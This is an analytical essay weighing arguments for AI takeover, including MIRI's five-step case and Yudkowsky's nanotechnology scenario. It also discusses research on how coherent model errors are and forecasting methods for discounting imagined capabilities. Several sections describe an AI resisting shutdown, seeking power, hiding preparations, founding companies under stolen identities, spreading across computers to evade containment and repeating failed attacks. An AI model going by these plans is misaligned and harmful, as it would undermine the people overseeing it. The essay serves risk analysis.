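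## Flawless agents in arguments about AI takeover

Arguments that AI could take control of the world often involve a flawless mind, partly because theorists have an exact mathematical description of one. People who imagine such a mind leave out wrong beliefs, bad plans and mistaken guesses about others, much as people who imagine a flawless bomber leave out bad weather and forced landings.

### Ideal agents

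An *expected-utility maximiser* is an agent that gives every possible outcome a number, called its utility, and always chooses the action with the highest average utility:

*EU*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*)

The sum covers every outcome *o*, where *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability of *o* if the agent takes action *a*, and *U*(*o*) is the utility of *o*. Suppose one action has a 90 per cent chance of a result worth 10, another has a 50 per cent chance of a result worth 30, and both are otherwise worth nothing. Their expected utilities are 9 and 15, so the agent takes the second. The definition covers only how the agent chooses, so the agent's probabilities may be wrong, and it may have no good actions available.

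AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, also has a rule for calculating the probabilities. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* places it in an unknown world and assumes only that a computer could generate that world. AIXI considers every program that would have produced what it has observed so far. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI uses these weights to calculate the average future reward of every possible plan. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and calculates again.

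Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can work out for every program whether it will ever finish. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program can reliably find even a nearly optimal policy and then stop. A program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on such a policy, but nobody can tell when it has settled.

Theorists use AIXI as a standard of comparison. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes it as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm", and *2006* (2007), a survey of 75 years of AI, calls it a yardstick for practical systems. Ignoring the limits of computers also helps show which problems better computers would not solve. For example, if an agent with unlimited computing power would still do harm because someone gave it the wrong reward, more computing power would not prevent that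 harm.

But a limiting case doesn't predict how real systems will perform. Physicists can calculate that no heat engine working between 800 and 300 kelvin can be more than 62.5 per cent efficient, but no engineer expects next year's engine to reach that figure. Even AIXI would not always win. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that AIXI is optimal only in the sense that no other agent can beat it in one environment without doing worse in another. Agents that start with knowledge of the Earth would do better here. AIXI would have to learn about roads before it could drive, and the book warns that you would not want it to drive your car.

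### The takeover argument in steps

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky works, has warned about superintelligence for many years. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that building it with anything like today's methods would probably cause human extinction. The argument has five main steps:

| Step | MIRI's reason | Ability the AI needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses humans | Computers are faster than brains and easier to enlarge | More than people have, but not perfection |
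| It pursues long-term goals | Long projects require persistence | Enough to recover from most mistakes |
| Its goals are wrong | Developers do not know how to train an AI to have a particular goal | None, since this is the developers' failure |
| It seeks power and resists being switched off | Both help with almost any goal | Enough to realise this |
| It defeats humanity | It thinks faster and invents better technology | Depends on the method |

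MIRI's leaders put the probability of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervene aggressively.

Only the last step in the argument for AI takeover can require near-perfect ability. Training is a safeguard against wrong goals, so faults in training support the step about wrong goals, and anyone who assumes that training works perfectly will underestimate the risk. Pointing out that AI systems are full of bugs therefore weakens the last step but strengthens the one about wrong goals.

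Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) gives an example of the last step. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any mental work a person can.) In the scenario, as quoted in *Contra EY*, a reply to the essay, an AI orders proteins over the internet and persuades someone to mix them. The mixture forms a microscopic factory that builds "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air. These spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. He calls this a lower bound on what a sufficiently powerful AI could do, so he is not predicting that it will use this exact method.

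The scenario works only if the AI makes almost no mistakes. It must design the proteins, the factory and the machines correctly with little or no testing, and without making anyone suspicious. It could try again after a failure, but every new batch of proteins would take time and might attract attention.

### Attempts to build a nanofactory

In *“Diamondoid bacteria” nanobots*, a computational physicist writing as titotal (2023) investigated how close anyone has come to building such machines. Yudkowsky seems to have invented the phrase "diamondoid bacteria", but scientists had already studied how to build diamond-like structures by placing a few atoms at a time with a tiny tool. In the early 2000s, some of them formed a group to develop a nanofactory, a machine that could make many products this way, including copies of itself. They planned to complete three of their four stages by 2023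 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes an unbuilt device that might fit on a desk and could be a "high quality, extremely low cost, and very flexible manufacturing system". Rickover's academic reactor was also unbuilt, small, cheap and suitable for many purposes.

Nearly all the group's research was theoretical. In one simulation, a tool was meant to carry a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface and leave them there as it pulled away. It failed four times out of five with a germanium tip and every time with a silicon one. The tools would also have stuck together if they touched. In a later simulation, the germanium tip worked every time, but titotal doubts this result.

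Only one experimental team took part, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. It spent ten months on diamond and obtained a few poor images of the surface. Without a clear image, the researchers could not have told whether they had placed an atom correctly. They switched to silicon, which is easier to prepare, and flipped a tiny mechanical switch. As far as titotal could find, the collaboration never placed any atoms on diamond. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that nanofactories of this kind would arrive by 2010, but titotal guesses that they are still at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all.

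The calculations had not prepared anyone for how hard it would be to see a diamond surface, and an AI that worked only from published theory could have missed this too. But ten months of work by one team cannot show that nanofactories are impossible. Moriarty's difficulties were practical, and better instruments might remove them. Living cells already build complicated molecules and copy themselves, and titotal is more hopeful about machines made from DNA.

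Some readers of titotal's post objected that human failures are weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, and that AI could kill everyone without nanotechnology. Another reader replied that the scenario in which this happens without warning does depend on nanotechnology. An AI without nanofactories would need mines, power stations and chip factories to survive, and people run all of these. This reply seems right whether the AI is methodical or impatient, since it would need electricity either way.

 

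### Fast thinking and slow experiments

*Contra EY* objects more broadly that no intelligence can skip trial and error. The Wright brothers took four years to build a working aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. LED lights took at least 30 years to become useful in homes and offices. An AI would need people to carry out its experiments until it had capable robots, so the post predicts that it would take at least 30 years to manage without people.

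That figure is weak because it depends on which starting point the author chooses. The post counts 40 years from Einstein's theory of relativity to the atomic bomb, but physicists discovered nuclear fission less than seven years before Hiroshima. A lack of money or interest also delayed many inventions for years. The author still expects an AI to kill everyone eventually, and disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about when.

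MIRI accepts part of the objection. It imagines a superintelligence as, at the very least, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people, and grants that they could not invent things 10,000 times as fast. A simple formula shows why:

*T* = *W* + *D*/*s*

The total time an AI needs for an invention is *T* = *W* + *D*/*s*, where *W* is the time spent building and testing, *D* is the time a person would spend thinking, and *s* is how many times faster the AI thinks. Suppose an invention takes people eight years of thinking and two years of building and testing. With *s* at 10,000, the thinking takes about seven hours, but the building and testing still take two years, so the AI is five times as fast as people. MIRI writes that such an AI would make 200 years of scientific progress every week, but MIRI's own reasoning supports only 200 years of thought.

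To go faster, the AI would have to reduce *W*. MIRI expects it to "treat everything like a space probe", planning carefully, running simulations that take little compute, and doing few physical tests. It would also prefer very small machines or microbes, because experiments on them are quicker. If it needed only a quarter of the testing, the invention would take six months.

Careful planning does reduce the number of tests needed, but space engineers rely on parts and physical laws that other people have tested for decades, and they still lose probes. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric. An AI building the first machine of its kind would have less experience to draw on.

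### Whether an AI would wait

In a discussion of *The first AGI will be a buggy mess*, titotal argues that an AI would need much greater ability to defeat all of humanity than to escape and attack people. Developers fix faults that affect an AI's intended work, but nobody will debug the diplomatic skills of an AI that designs paperclips. There is also no training data on running a secret worldwide conspiracy. If this is right, the first AI systems to attack would probably fail, giving people a warning and some examples to study.

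Other participants replied that a clever AI would know its own weaknesses and wait until it had fixed them. They also noted that AI went quickly from beating good Go players to beating the best, which suggests the period of dangerous but beatable AI could be short. In titotal's view, taking over the world is more like driving than like Go, because an AI can't practise it millions of times against itself.

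Waiting is a sensible strategy, but it requires an AI to judge its own abilities accurately, which it might also fail to do. It might also attack early because it expected its developers to replace it or a rival AI to overtake it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not wait until they could avoid discovery, although the break-in was nothing like an attempt to take over the world.

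### Winning without being perfect

An AI needs only to do better than its opponents. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human without playing perfectly. The comparison leaves out resources, since chess players start with the same pieces. A chess program that started with only its king and pawns would lose to any competent player, and an AI would likewise start without an army or a factory of its own.

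It may also be hard for AI to do much better than people at some tasks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a "normal" technology, argue that chance limits how well anyone can do in many fields, and that people are already near the limit. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that human methods of predicting protein structures had stalled at about 40 per cent accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent. AI's recent proofs in mathematics support the reply. But proteins and proofs have right answers that we can check, and it is less clear how much AI could improve on people's predictions of wars or elections.

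Defenders also point out that an AI could copy itself and try many plans, only one of which would have to work. This helps an attacker a great deal if failure costs nothing. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure leads people to shut the AI down for good with probability *c*. If the AI keeps trying until it wins or people stop it, its chance of winning is

*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*c*]

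Suppose each attempt by an AI to take over has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, and each failed attempt has a 1 per cent chance of getting the AI stopped for good. If it keeps trying, it wins 84 per cent of the time. If each failure instead has a 50 per cent chance of getting it stopped, it wins less than 10 per cent of the time, however many attempts it is willing to make. An unreliable attacker can therefore be very dangerous to people who ignore its failures.

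MIRI suggests that an AI could avoid this problem by preparing many attacks at once. But if people have a 10 per cent chance of discovering each of ten independent preparations, they have a 65 per cent chance of discovering at least one.

### Dangerous AI with ordinary abilities

Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* considers an AI takeover without the abilities that sceptics find hardest to believe. It assumes that nanotechnology can do no more than biology already does, and that an AI can't make itself vastly more intelligent or persuade people better than the best human con artist. The AI keeps its speed, memory and skill at planning. The essay also assumes that safety work has failed and that the AI has a harmful goal, so it examines only the last step of the takeover argument.

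The essay compares its hypothetical AI to Google's staff if they could share thoughts, remember as much as they liked and think 100 times as fast. It concludes that such a group could threaten human survival, given enough time. In one scenario, an AI uses a stolen identity to set up a company and hires a representative who never meets the supposed founder. The company then builds robots until its factories can run without people. In another, the AI pays people online to do tasks for it.

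These plans use methods that human criminals and companies already use. They can survive many mistakes, because a company can replace a bad supplier or redesign a robot that falls over. They are also slow and involve many people who might notice something odd. Nintil doubts that an AI could develop good robots without trial and error and experts on site. By late 2026, AI agents could do a week's programming, but humanoid robots did only simple, repetitive factory work, so the online part of the scenario was much closer to being possible than the factories.

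The essay also argues that a large AI model needs a data centre to run well, so protecting a small number of data centres would make the model easier to contain. Some of the essay's reviewers objected that an AI might spread its work across many computers or shrink itself to fit smaller ones.

### Systematic and inconsistent errors

An AI that makes mistakes might still pursue a bad goal consistently, or it might fail in a different way each time. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed a "hot mess" theory that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. The early evidence was a survey in which separate groups of people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence and by coherence.

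Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, then measured AI models' errors directly. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9. Both have an average squared error of 9, but only the first always errs in the same direction. The researchers called variance's share of the total error *error-incoherence*. It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

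They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. Variance's share grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This is partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also appeared when the researchers compared longer and shorter answers to the same question, even though both were about equally accurate.

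The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent ones on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures might look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their example is an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

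*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this measure has little to do with danger. It would rate a superintelligence as highly incoherent if its rare mistakes were random, and a broken model as perfectly coherent if it always gave the same wrong answer. The post also points out that larger models in another family, Gemma 3, were more consistent on four of five groups of questions. One of the paper's authors replied that "coherence" was a confusing word and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. The researchers' summary now calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent.

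An incoherent agent can also do a lot of harm. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suggests asking how much influence a system has on the world, rather than how coherent it is. Humans contradict themselves and abandon their plans far more than worms do, but humans are much more dangerous to other animals.

Variance is also easier to remove than bias. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Suppose a model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 9, so variance makes up 90 per cent of its error. Averaging 32 answers cuts the variance to about 0.28, or 22 per cent of the remaining error. An AI that could run many copies of itself might compare their plans this way before acting, and its remaining errors would be mostly systematic. Hägele and colleagues note that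 it couldn't do the same with actions it can't undo.

The researchers also chose tasks with clear right answers, and they thought the models' training had rewarded roughly the right thing on those tasks. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model will pursue it more accurately, and the researchers worry that this bias would then dominate. Their results are therefore weak evidence against the step about wrong goals. The models they tested were from the summer of 2025 and could only complete much shorter tasks than models from late 2026.

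### Takeover by an AI with faults

Of all the takeover stories, the sudden one depends most on a flawless agent. In it, an AI secretly invents nanotechnology and kills everyone before anybody notices. Although nobody has shown that this is impossible, the AI would have to succeed at several unfamiliar tasks with hardly any practice, and the history of diamond research gives reason to expect trouble at the first of them.

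An AI with many faults could still manage a slower takeover. If it was better than people at most work, it could spend years gaining money, computers and control of factories, largely with people's help. Some of its plans would fail, and it would succeed only if people missed those failures or did too little about them. An AI with no consistent goal could also cause a disaster by accident, though this would not be a takeover.

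If AI systems have faults, MIRI's estimate of more than 90 per cent depends heavily on how people respond to warnings. MIRI is pessimistic about this too, arguing that recognising a dangerous AI would not make it safe, and that if one company stopped, less cautious ones would continue. These claims are about companies and governments, and could be true even if nobody ever builds a nanofactory.

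## How to discount an imagined capability, and when not to

Knowing that a feared machine will have faults does not tell an analyst how much weaker to assume it will be. Someone who halves every alarming estimate "to be realistic" is guessing, and would halve a good estimate as readily as a bad one. A capability discount needs reasons that other people can check. An analyst can build one in five steps:

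1. Split the capability into the tasks it requires.
2. Record whether anyone has shown each task on paper, in a laboratory or in ordinary use.
3. Find a reference class and see how well its members worked in practice.
4. Replace the single figure with a range.
5. Give the discount an expiry date.

Splitting the capability into tasks keeps people from treating one impressive success as proof that the rest will work. A robot that can fold a shirt on a table may not be able to find the shirt. But the list of tasks will probably be incomplete, since even car mechanics overlooked missing branches in a fault tree. A reference class helps because past results include the effects of faults that nobody thought to list.

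### Reference-class forecasting

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed this method in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Defense Department's research agency. They observe that people who plan a project think about its details and ignore how long similar projects took. A building opens on time only if no strike, storm or late delivery holds it up. Each may be unlikely, but the chance of at least one can be high.

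Kahneman had made this mistake himself. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells how Kahneman and some colleagues were writing a school curriculum in Israel and expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. When asked about similar teams, the group's curriculum expert recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this but had not used it. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

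Kahneman and Tversky did not want forecasters to throw away what they knew about the case in hand. They suggested moving the first guess towards the average of the reference class:

estimate = *m* + *ρ*(*g* − *m*)

Here *m* is the class average, *g* is the first guess, and *ρ* is the correlation between such guesses and the outcomes. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and similar books sell 4,000 on average. If the publisher's guesses have a correlation of 0.6 with sales, the corrected estimate is 8,800. If the guesses were worthless, *ρ* would be zero and the estimate would be 4,000 for every book.

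The forecast's range also needs correcting, because people tend to make it too narrow. When people gave ranges that they were 98 per cent sure contained the right answer, the answer typically fell outside more than 25 per cent of the time. Kahneman and Tversky recommended starting from the spread of results in the reference class and multiplying its width by √(1 − *ρ*²). A correlation *ρ* of 0.4 makes the range only 8 per cent narrower, so some insight into a case should leave a forecaster almost as unsure as having none.

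An expert might object that this method will rarely predict an exceptional result. Kahneman and Tversky accept this, but reply that a forecaster can catch a few exceptions only by wrongly predicting many others. That is a good reply for a publisher, who loses money on false hopes. It is weaker when the forecast concerns a threat, because one missed catastrophe can do more harm than many false alarms. They also acknowledge that nobody had systematically tested their procedure.

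Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large building projects, later helped put the method into practice. For British roads, he used the cost overruns of 172 completed projects. A planner who wants an even chance of staying within budget should add 15 per cent to the estimate, and one who wants an 80 per cent chance should add 32 per cent. For railways, the additions are 40 and 57 per cent.

The first recorded use was in Edinburgh in 2004, when consultants checked the budget for a proposed tram line. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25 per cent for surprises, for a total of about £320 million. Based on the railway figures, the budget needed to be £357 million to have an even chance of being enough, and £400 million to have an 80 per cent chance. The consultants thought even these amounts were probably too low because the plans were at an early stage.

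Flyvbjerg concedes that a suitable reference class is harder to find when a technology is new, as is usual with an imagined threat. Kahneman and Tversky's partial solution was to change the unit of comparison. A forecaster can't usefully compare the cost of a new aircraft with that of a new drug, but can compare the percentages by which such projects exceed their budgets. An analyst of threats could similarly compare different tools by how well each worked in use relative to its demonstrations. RAND's equation for chemical plants is a reference class of this kind, since it predicts output as a share of what the designers intended.

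A very broad class produces much vaguer answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a method by Tom Davidson that estimates when AGI will arrive partly from how often other ambitious technologies have succeeded. Its central estimates range from the 2030s to the middle of the century, depending on what counts as one attempt and how fast research is growing. According to the paper, the method is useful mainly as a check on forecasts built from technical details, which may all share the same mistake. It is little help to a planner who needs to know what criminals can do next year.

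### The Treasury's adjustments for optimism

The British government makes its officials correct for optimism when they propose a project. HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias* gives percentages for officials who have no better evidence:

| Type of project | Added to capital cost | Added to building time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 2–24 per cent | 1–4 per cent |
| Non-standard buildings | 4–51 per cent | 2–39 per cent |
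| Standard civil engineering | 3–44 per cent | 1–20 per cent |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 6–66 per cent | 3–25 per cent |
| Equipment and development | 10–200 per cent | 10–54 per cent |

The last row includes software and "leading edge projects", so it is closest to an imagined technology. Officials start with the higher figure, which is the average past overrun at the outline stage, not the worst possible one. They may reduce it only with clear evidence that they have dealt with particular causes of overruns.

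These percentages are old but still in use. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) applies the 66 per cent figure to an unusual piece of infrastructure with an estimated cost of £100 million, raising it to £166 million. The planners then find a risk that would cost £30 million, and spend £10 million to prevent it. The expected cost becomes £110 million, the remaining adjustment is £36 million, and the total falls to £146 million. The adjustment shrinks as planners remove the faults that justified it, but only by the amount they can account for.

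HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026*, the government's main guide to judging proposals, tells public bodies to use their own past forecasting errors, and to use the general percentages only if they have no record of those errors. It also tells them to lower their estimates of a project's benefits, but the Treasury's table has no figures for benefits because the consultants who compiled it could not find enough data.

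The missing figure is the one that matters most for a threat model, because an attacker's "benefit" is whatever the machine is supposed to do. Cost figures are less useful. If a weapon costs three times what its makers expected, a small gang may have to give up, but a government may still pay for it.

The Treasury suggests managing without the figure by calculating how far the benefits could fall before the project stopped being worthwhile. A defender can do the same. If a £1,000 lock would prevent a £50,000 theft, it is worth buying as long as the chance of that theft is above 2 per cent. A defender who puts the chance between 5 and 30 per cent should buy the lock, and does not need a better estimate.

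### Technology readiness levels

Engineers rate how far a technology has come using *technology readiness levels*, a scale from 1 to 9 that NASA introduced. In the National Academies' *Table of Technology Readiness Levels*, researchers have observed the basic principles at level 1 and tested components in a laboratory at level 4. At level 7, a full-scale prototype has worked in realistic surroundings, and at level 9 the finished system is in operation. Many imagined threats combine parts at very different levels.

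*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021) gives a whole system the readiness level of its least developed part. The rule is useful for the nanofactory, which had detailed designs for its products but no tool that could place an atom on diamond. It prevents an analyst from averaging the levels of finished and imagined parts and rating the whole system as half ready.

A technology's readiness level depends on the conditions in which it has been tested, and does not measure danger. The *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from GAO, the US government's auditor, warns that an assessment does not assign a level of risk to a project or show whether the project will meet its cost and performance goals. The guide also treats a proven technology as needing a new assessment when someone puts it to a new use. A driverless taxi at level 9 for carrying passengers might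 be at level 3 for carrying stolen goods past a police roadblock.

The scale works especially badly for AI. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, note that an AI system can reach level 7 and still fail when it meets something unlike its training data. For instance, a system that recognises targets in clear weather may fail in fog, and one successful field test would not reveal this. They propose judging military AI on five additional criteria, including the quality of its data and whether its operators know how to use it. According to *RAIL* (2026), researchers who used a scale of this sort found that some commercial products at level 9 scored only 1 once they accounted for AI-specific risks.

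An attacker may be able to use a system too unreliable for an army to trust. A thief, for example, can use software that fails nineteen times out of twenty if a failed attempt does him little harm. A low score on a scale designed for buyers such as armies is therefore weak evidence that a tool is harmless.

### Invoice fraud at two dates

Suppose an insurer covers small companies against invoice fraud, in which a thief poses as a supplier and asks a company to pay its next bill into a new account. In March 2025 the insurer reads a warning that AI agents can now commit this crime from start to finish without human help. It splits the capability into four tasks and estimates how often an agent would succeed at each one, assuming it had succeeded at those before. In December 2026 it does this again. All the figures are invented:

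| Task | March 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whom the company pays | Laboratory, 70 per cent | In use, 90 per cent |
| Write a convincing request | In use, 90 per cent | In use, 95 per cent |
| Get past the company's checks | Laboratory, 25 per cent | In use, 50 per cent |
| Move the money before the bank freezes it | Paper, 20 per cent | Laboratory, 40 per cent |
| All four | 3 per cent | 17 per cent |

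The insurer's reference class is earlier tools for automating fraud, which had succeeded in 1 per cent of attempts on average. The insurer thinks its guesses correlate with results at about 0.5, so it moves its March 2025 estimate halfway towards that average, from 3 to 2 per cent. The idealised agent would succeed every time, so the capability discount is 98 per cent.

The insurer is least sure of its estimates for the last two tasks. The combined rate would be about 0.8 per cent if both estimates are twice what they should be, and about 13 per cent if both are half. It therefore records 2 per cent, with a range from 0.8 to 13. A narrower range would hide the fact that two of the four figures are little more than guesses.

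By December 2026, the reference class includes newer AI tools, and its average has risen to 5 per cent. Halfway between 5 and 17 is 11 per cent. The insurer now has better evidence about the last two tasks and thinks each figure could be wrong by a third in either direction, which gives a range of 8 to 30 per cent. If it had kept using the old discount, it would have underestimated the success rate more than fivefold.

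The insurer could have anticipated this when it chose an expiry date. Under the half-life model, doubling an agent's time horizon raises its success rate on a given task to the square root of the old rate, so one doubling would turn 3 per cent into about 17 per cent. In early 2025 METR put the doubling time at seven months, so the insurer should have planned to review its figures by the autumn. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would need to review them every few months, whereas a discount on a chemical plant could safely last for years. Reviewing after each doubling is a crude rule, since fraud is messier than METR's tasks, but it gives a much better date than "when things change".

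A long period of slow progress is not a good reason to predict that a capability will arrive later. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which the best models rose only from zero in 2020 to 5 per cent in 2024. Many people therefore expected real progress to take years, but in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76 per cent.

The insurer's threat model has to include the number of attempts as well as the success rate. If criminals send 1,000 requests at a 2 per cent success rate, 20 companies lose money, and cheap agents make it easy to send many more. The insurer also has to discount the safeguards it assumes. If it assumes that banks always freeze a suspicious payment, it sets the chance of success on the last task to zero and predicts no fraud.

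### More than one route

Gwern Branwen's essay *Technology Forecasting* suggests a serious gap in the insurer's table. It argues that critics usually pick one way a technology might work, find a weak step in it and declare the whole idea hopeless. But inventors can replace or avoid the weak step, so a technology fails only if every route to it fails. A critic who proved that people could never fly by flapping wings would still have been wrong to conclude that people could never fly.

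In March 2025 the weakest step in the fraud was moving the money. If a criminal did that step, succeeding 80 per cent of the time, and left the rest to the AI, the overall success rate would rise from 3 to about 13 per cent. An insurer that analysed only fully automatic fraud would have missed this version, which was more likely to succeed. The spies who used Claude in 2025 also kept people in charge of the most important steps.

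If five independent routes to a capability each have a 20 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 67 per cent. A critic who correctly judges that each route will probably fail would therefore be wrong to conclude that all five probably will.

The calculation changes if the routes share a step. Suppose all five need a material that the attacker has only a 30 per cent chance of obtaining, and each route has a 20 per cent chance of working once the attacker has it. The overall chance of success falls to about 20 per cent. A law of physics can also rule out every route at once. Branwen accepts that bottlenecks exist and compares two ways of making heavily edited human genomes. One requires turning stem cells into eggs or sperm and back again, for which there is probably only one workable procedure. The other builds the genome from chemicals, which researchers can do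 in several ways, so Branwen expects it to arrive sooner.

Branwen's argument is strongest when there is plenty of money and no deadline. One example is the Manhattan Project, which developed several ways of making material for an atomic bomb at once because nobody knew which would work. The US government could afford that in wartime, but a small group of criminals usually can't. An analyst estimating risk over the next two years should count only the routes that a particular attacker could pay for and finish in that time. Even if a route works, the result may still be unreliable, as with the first balloons, which let people fly but not choose where to land.

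### Why security engineers assume a capable attacker

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published rules for military ciphers. One, now called *Kerckhoffs's principle*, is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Enemies can learn a cipher's design by capturing equipment or bribing clerks, and an army can change a key in minutes but may need years to replace all its cipher machines. A designer who follows the rule doesn't have to estimate how likely the enemy is to learn the design.

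Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described an even more capable opponent in 1983. In the *Dolev-Yao model*, the attacker controls the whole network, can read, block, alter or repeat any message, and may also be a registered user. The only thing the attacker cannot do is break the encryption without the key.

A famous mistake shows why engineers find such an opponent useful. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a way for two computers to prove their identities by exchanging encrypted random numbers, which only the right computer could decrypt and send back. In 1995 Gavin Lowe found a flaw. If Alice's computer contacts a dishonest user, that user can pass her opening message on to Bob as if it came from her. Bob's computer replies with a number that only Alice's can decrypt. The dishonest user forwards this reply to Alice's computer, which decrypts the number and sends it back. The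 dishonest user can then use the number to convince Bob that he is talking to Alice.

Lowe fixed the flaw by adding Bob's name to the reply, so that Alice's computer could detect that it came from the wrong person. Someone who assumed that registered users were honest would have seen no reason to add it. The worst-case assumption was worth making because the repair was simple, a single flaw could affect every computer that used the method, and attackers look for whatever the designer considered too unlikely to prevent.

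The Dolev-Yao model does not forecast attacks, because it does not include how many attackers there are, what they want or how often they make mistakes. A bank should design its messages as if the model's attacker were on every network, but if it estimated next year's losses on the same assumption, it would expect to lose everything. Even this model is not the worst possible case, since it assumes that the encryption never fails.

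### The cost of preparing for everything

Changing a message costs very little, but many other precautions are expensive. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a paper for the Brookings Institution, examines what happens when governments plan around frightening stories about new technology. It distinguishes planning by probability from "possibilistic" planning, in which officials imagine what could happen and consider its effects without asking how likely it is.

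They see advantages in this second approach. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies had received warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, but dismissed the idea as highly unlikely. An exercise earlier that year simulated a smallpox attack and revealed that hospitals had little room for extra patients. Officials could use that finding in any epidemic, even if no one ever released smallpox.

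The story becomes a problem when officials treat it as a forecast. After 2001 some American leaders followed what became known as the "one percent doctrine", which held that a threat with a 1 per cent chance of being real should be treated as a certainty. Montgomery and Nelson call the resulting alarm about Iraq's weapons a tragic example.

If an attack would cost £1 billion and has a 1 per cent chance of happening, it is worth spending up to £10 million to prevent it. A government that follows the doctrine treats the attack as certain, so it would be willing to spend £1 billion, a hundred times as much. If it faced 50 such threats, it would be willing to spend £50 billion to avoid an expected loss of £500 million. No government can do that, so in practice governments protect people from the threats with the most vivid stories.

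Preparing for one disaster can also make another more likely. Montgomery and Nelson cite the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher, who found that 90 per cent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for it encouraged governments to keep missiles ready to launch within minutes, which made an accidental launch more likely.

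To avoid such mistakes, Montgomery and Nelson want planners to stay close to existing abilities and not make "heroic assumptions". This is good advice about organisations, because a scenario in which an enemy army adopts AI everywhere at once and uses it perfectly leaves out years of buying, testing and training. It is worse advice about the technology itself. Their examples of heroic assumptions include machine learning methods that did not yet exist, and a planner who excluded those in 2020 would have had no warning of agents that can do a week's programming. It is better to imagine new abilities and put an expiry date on the discount than to rule them out.

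### Safety thresholds at AI companies

AI companies have to decide what to do about dangerous abilities before anyone can measure them well. The leading companies publish safety frameworks that name abilities that would be especially harmful, such as giving someone substantial help in making a biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards for any model that has them.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model had reached the threshold for them. It said it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

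Anthropic combined caution with judgement in its 2026 decisions about whether its models could help with chemical and biological weapons. It has one threshold for help with known kinds of these weapons and a higher one for new kinds. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and safeguards, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

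These decisions resemble Kerckhoffs's principle more than the one percent doctrine. The company assumes the worst about one ability when deciding whether to add particular safeguards to its own product. A filter that blocks dangerous questions about viruses will also block some from students and vaccine researchers, but that harm is small compared with an epidemic, and the company can relax the filter later.

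In explaining this decision, the company said only that its tests did not rule out the possibility that the model could teach a novice to make a weapon, so the decision is not evidence that the model can. In the biology trial of summer 2025, novices with AI did no better at the core tasks than novices without it. That result does not make the May 2025 safeguards a mistake, because the company did not have it when it decided, and the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect.

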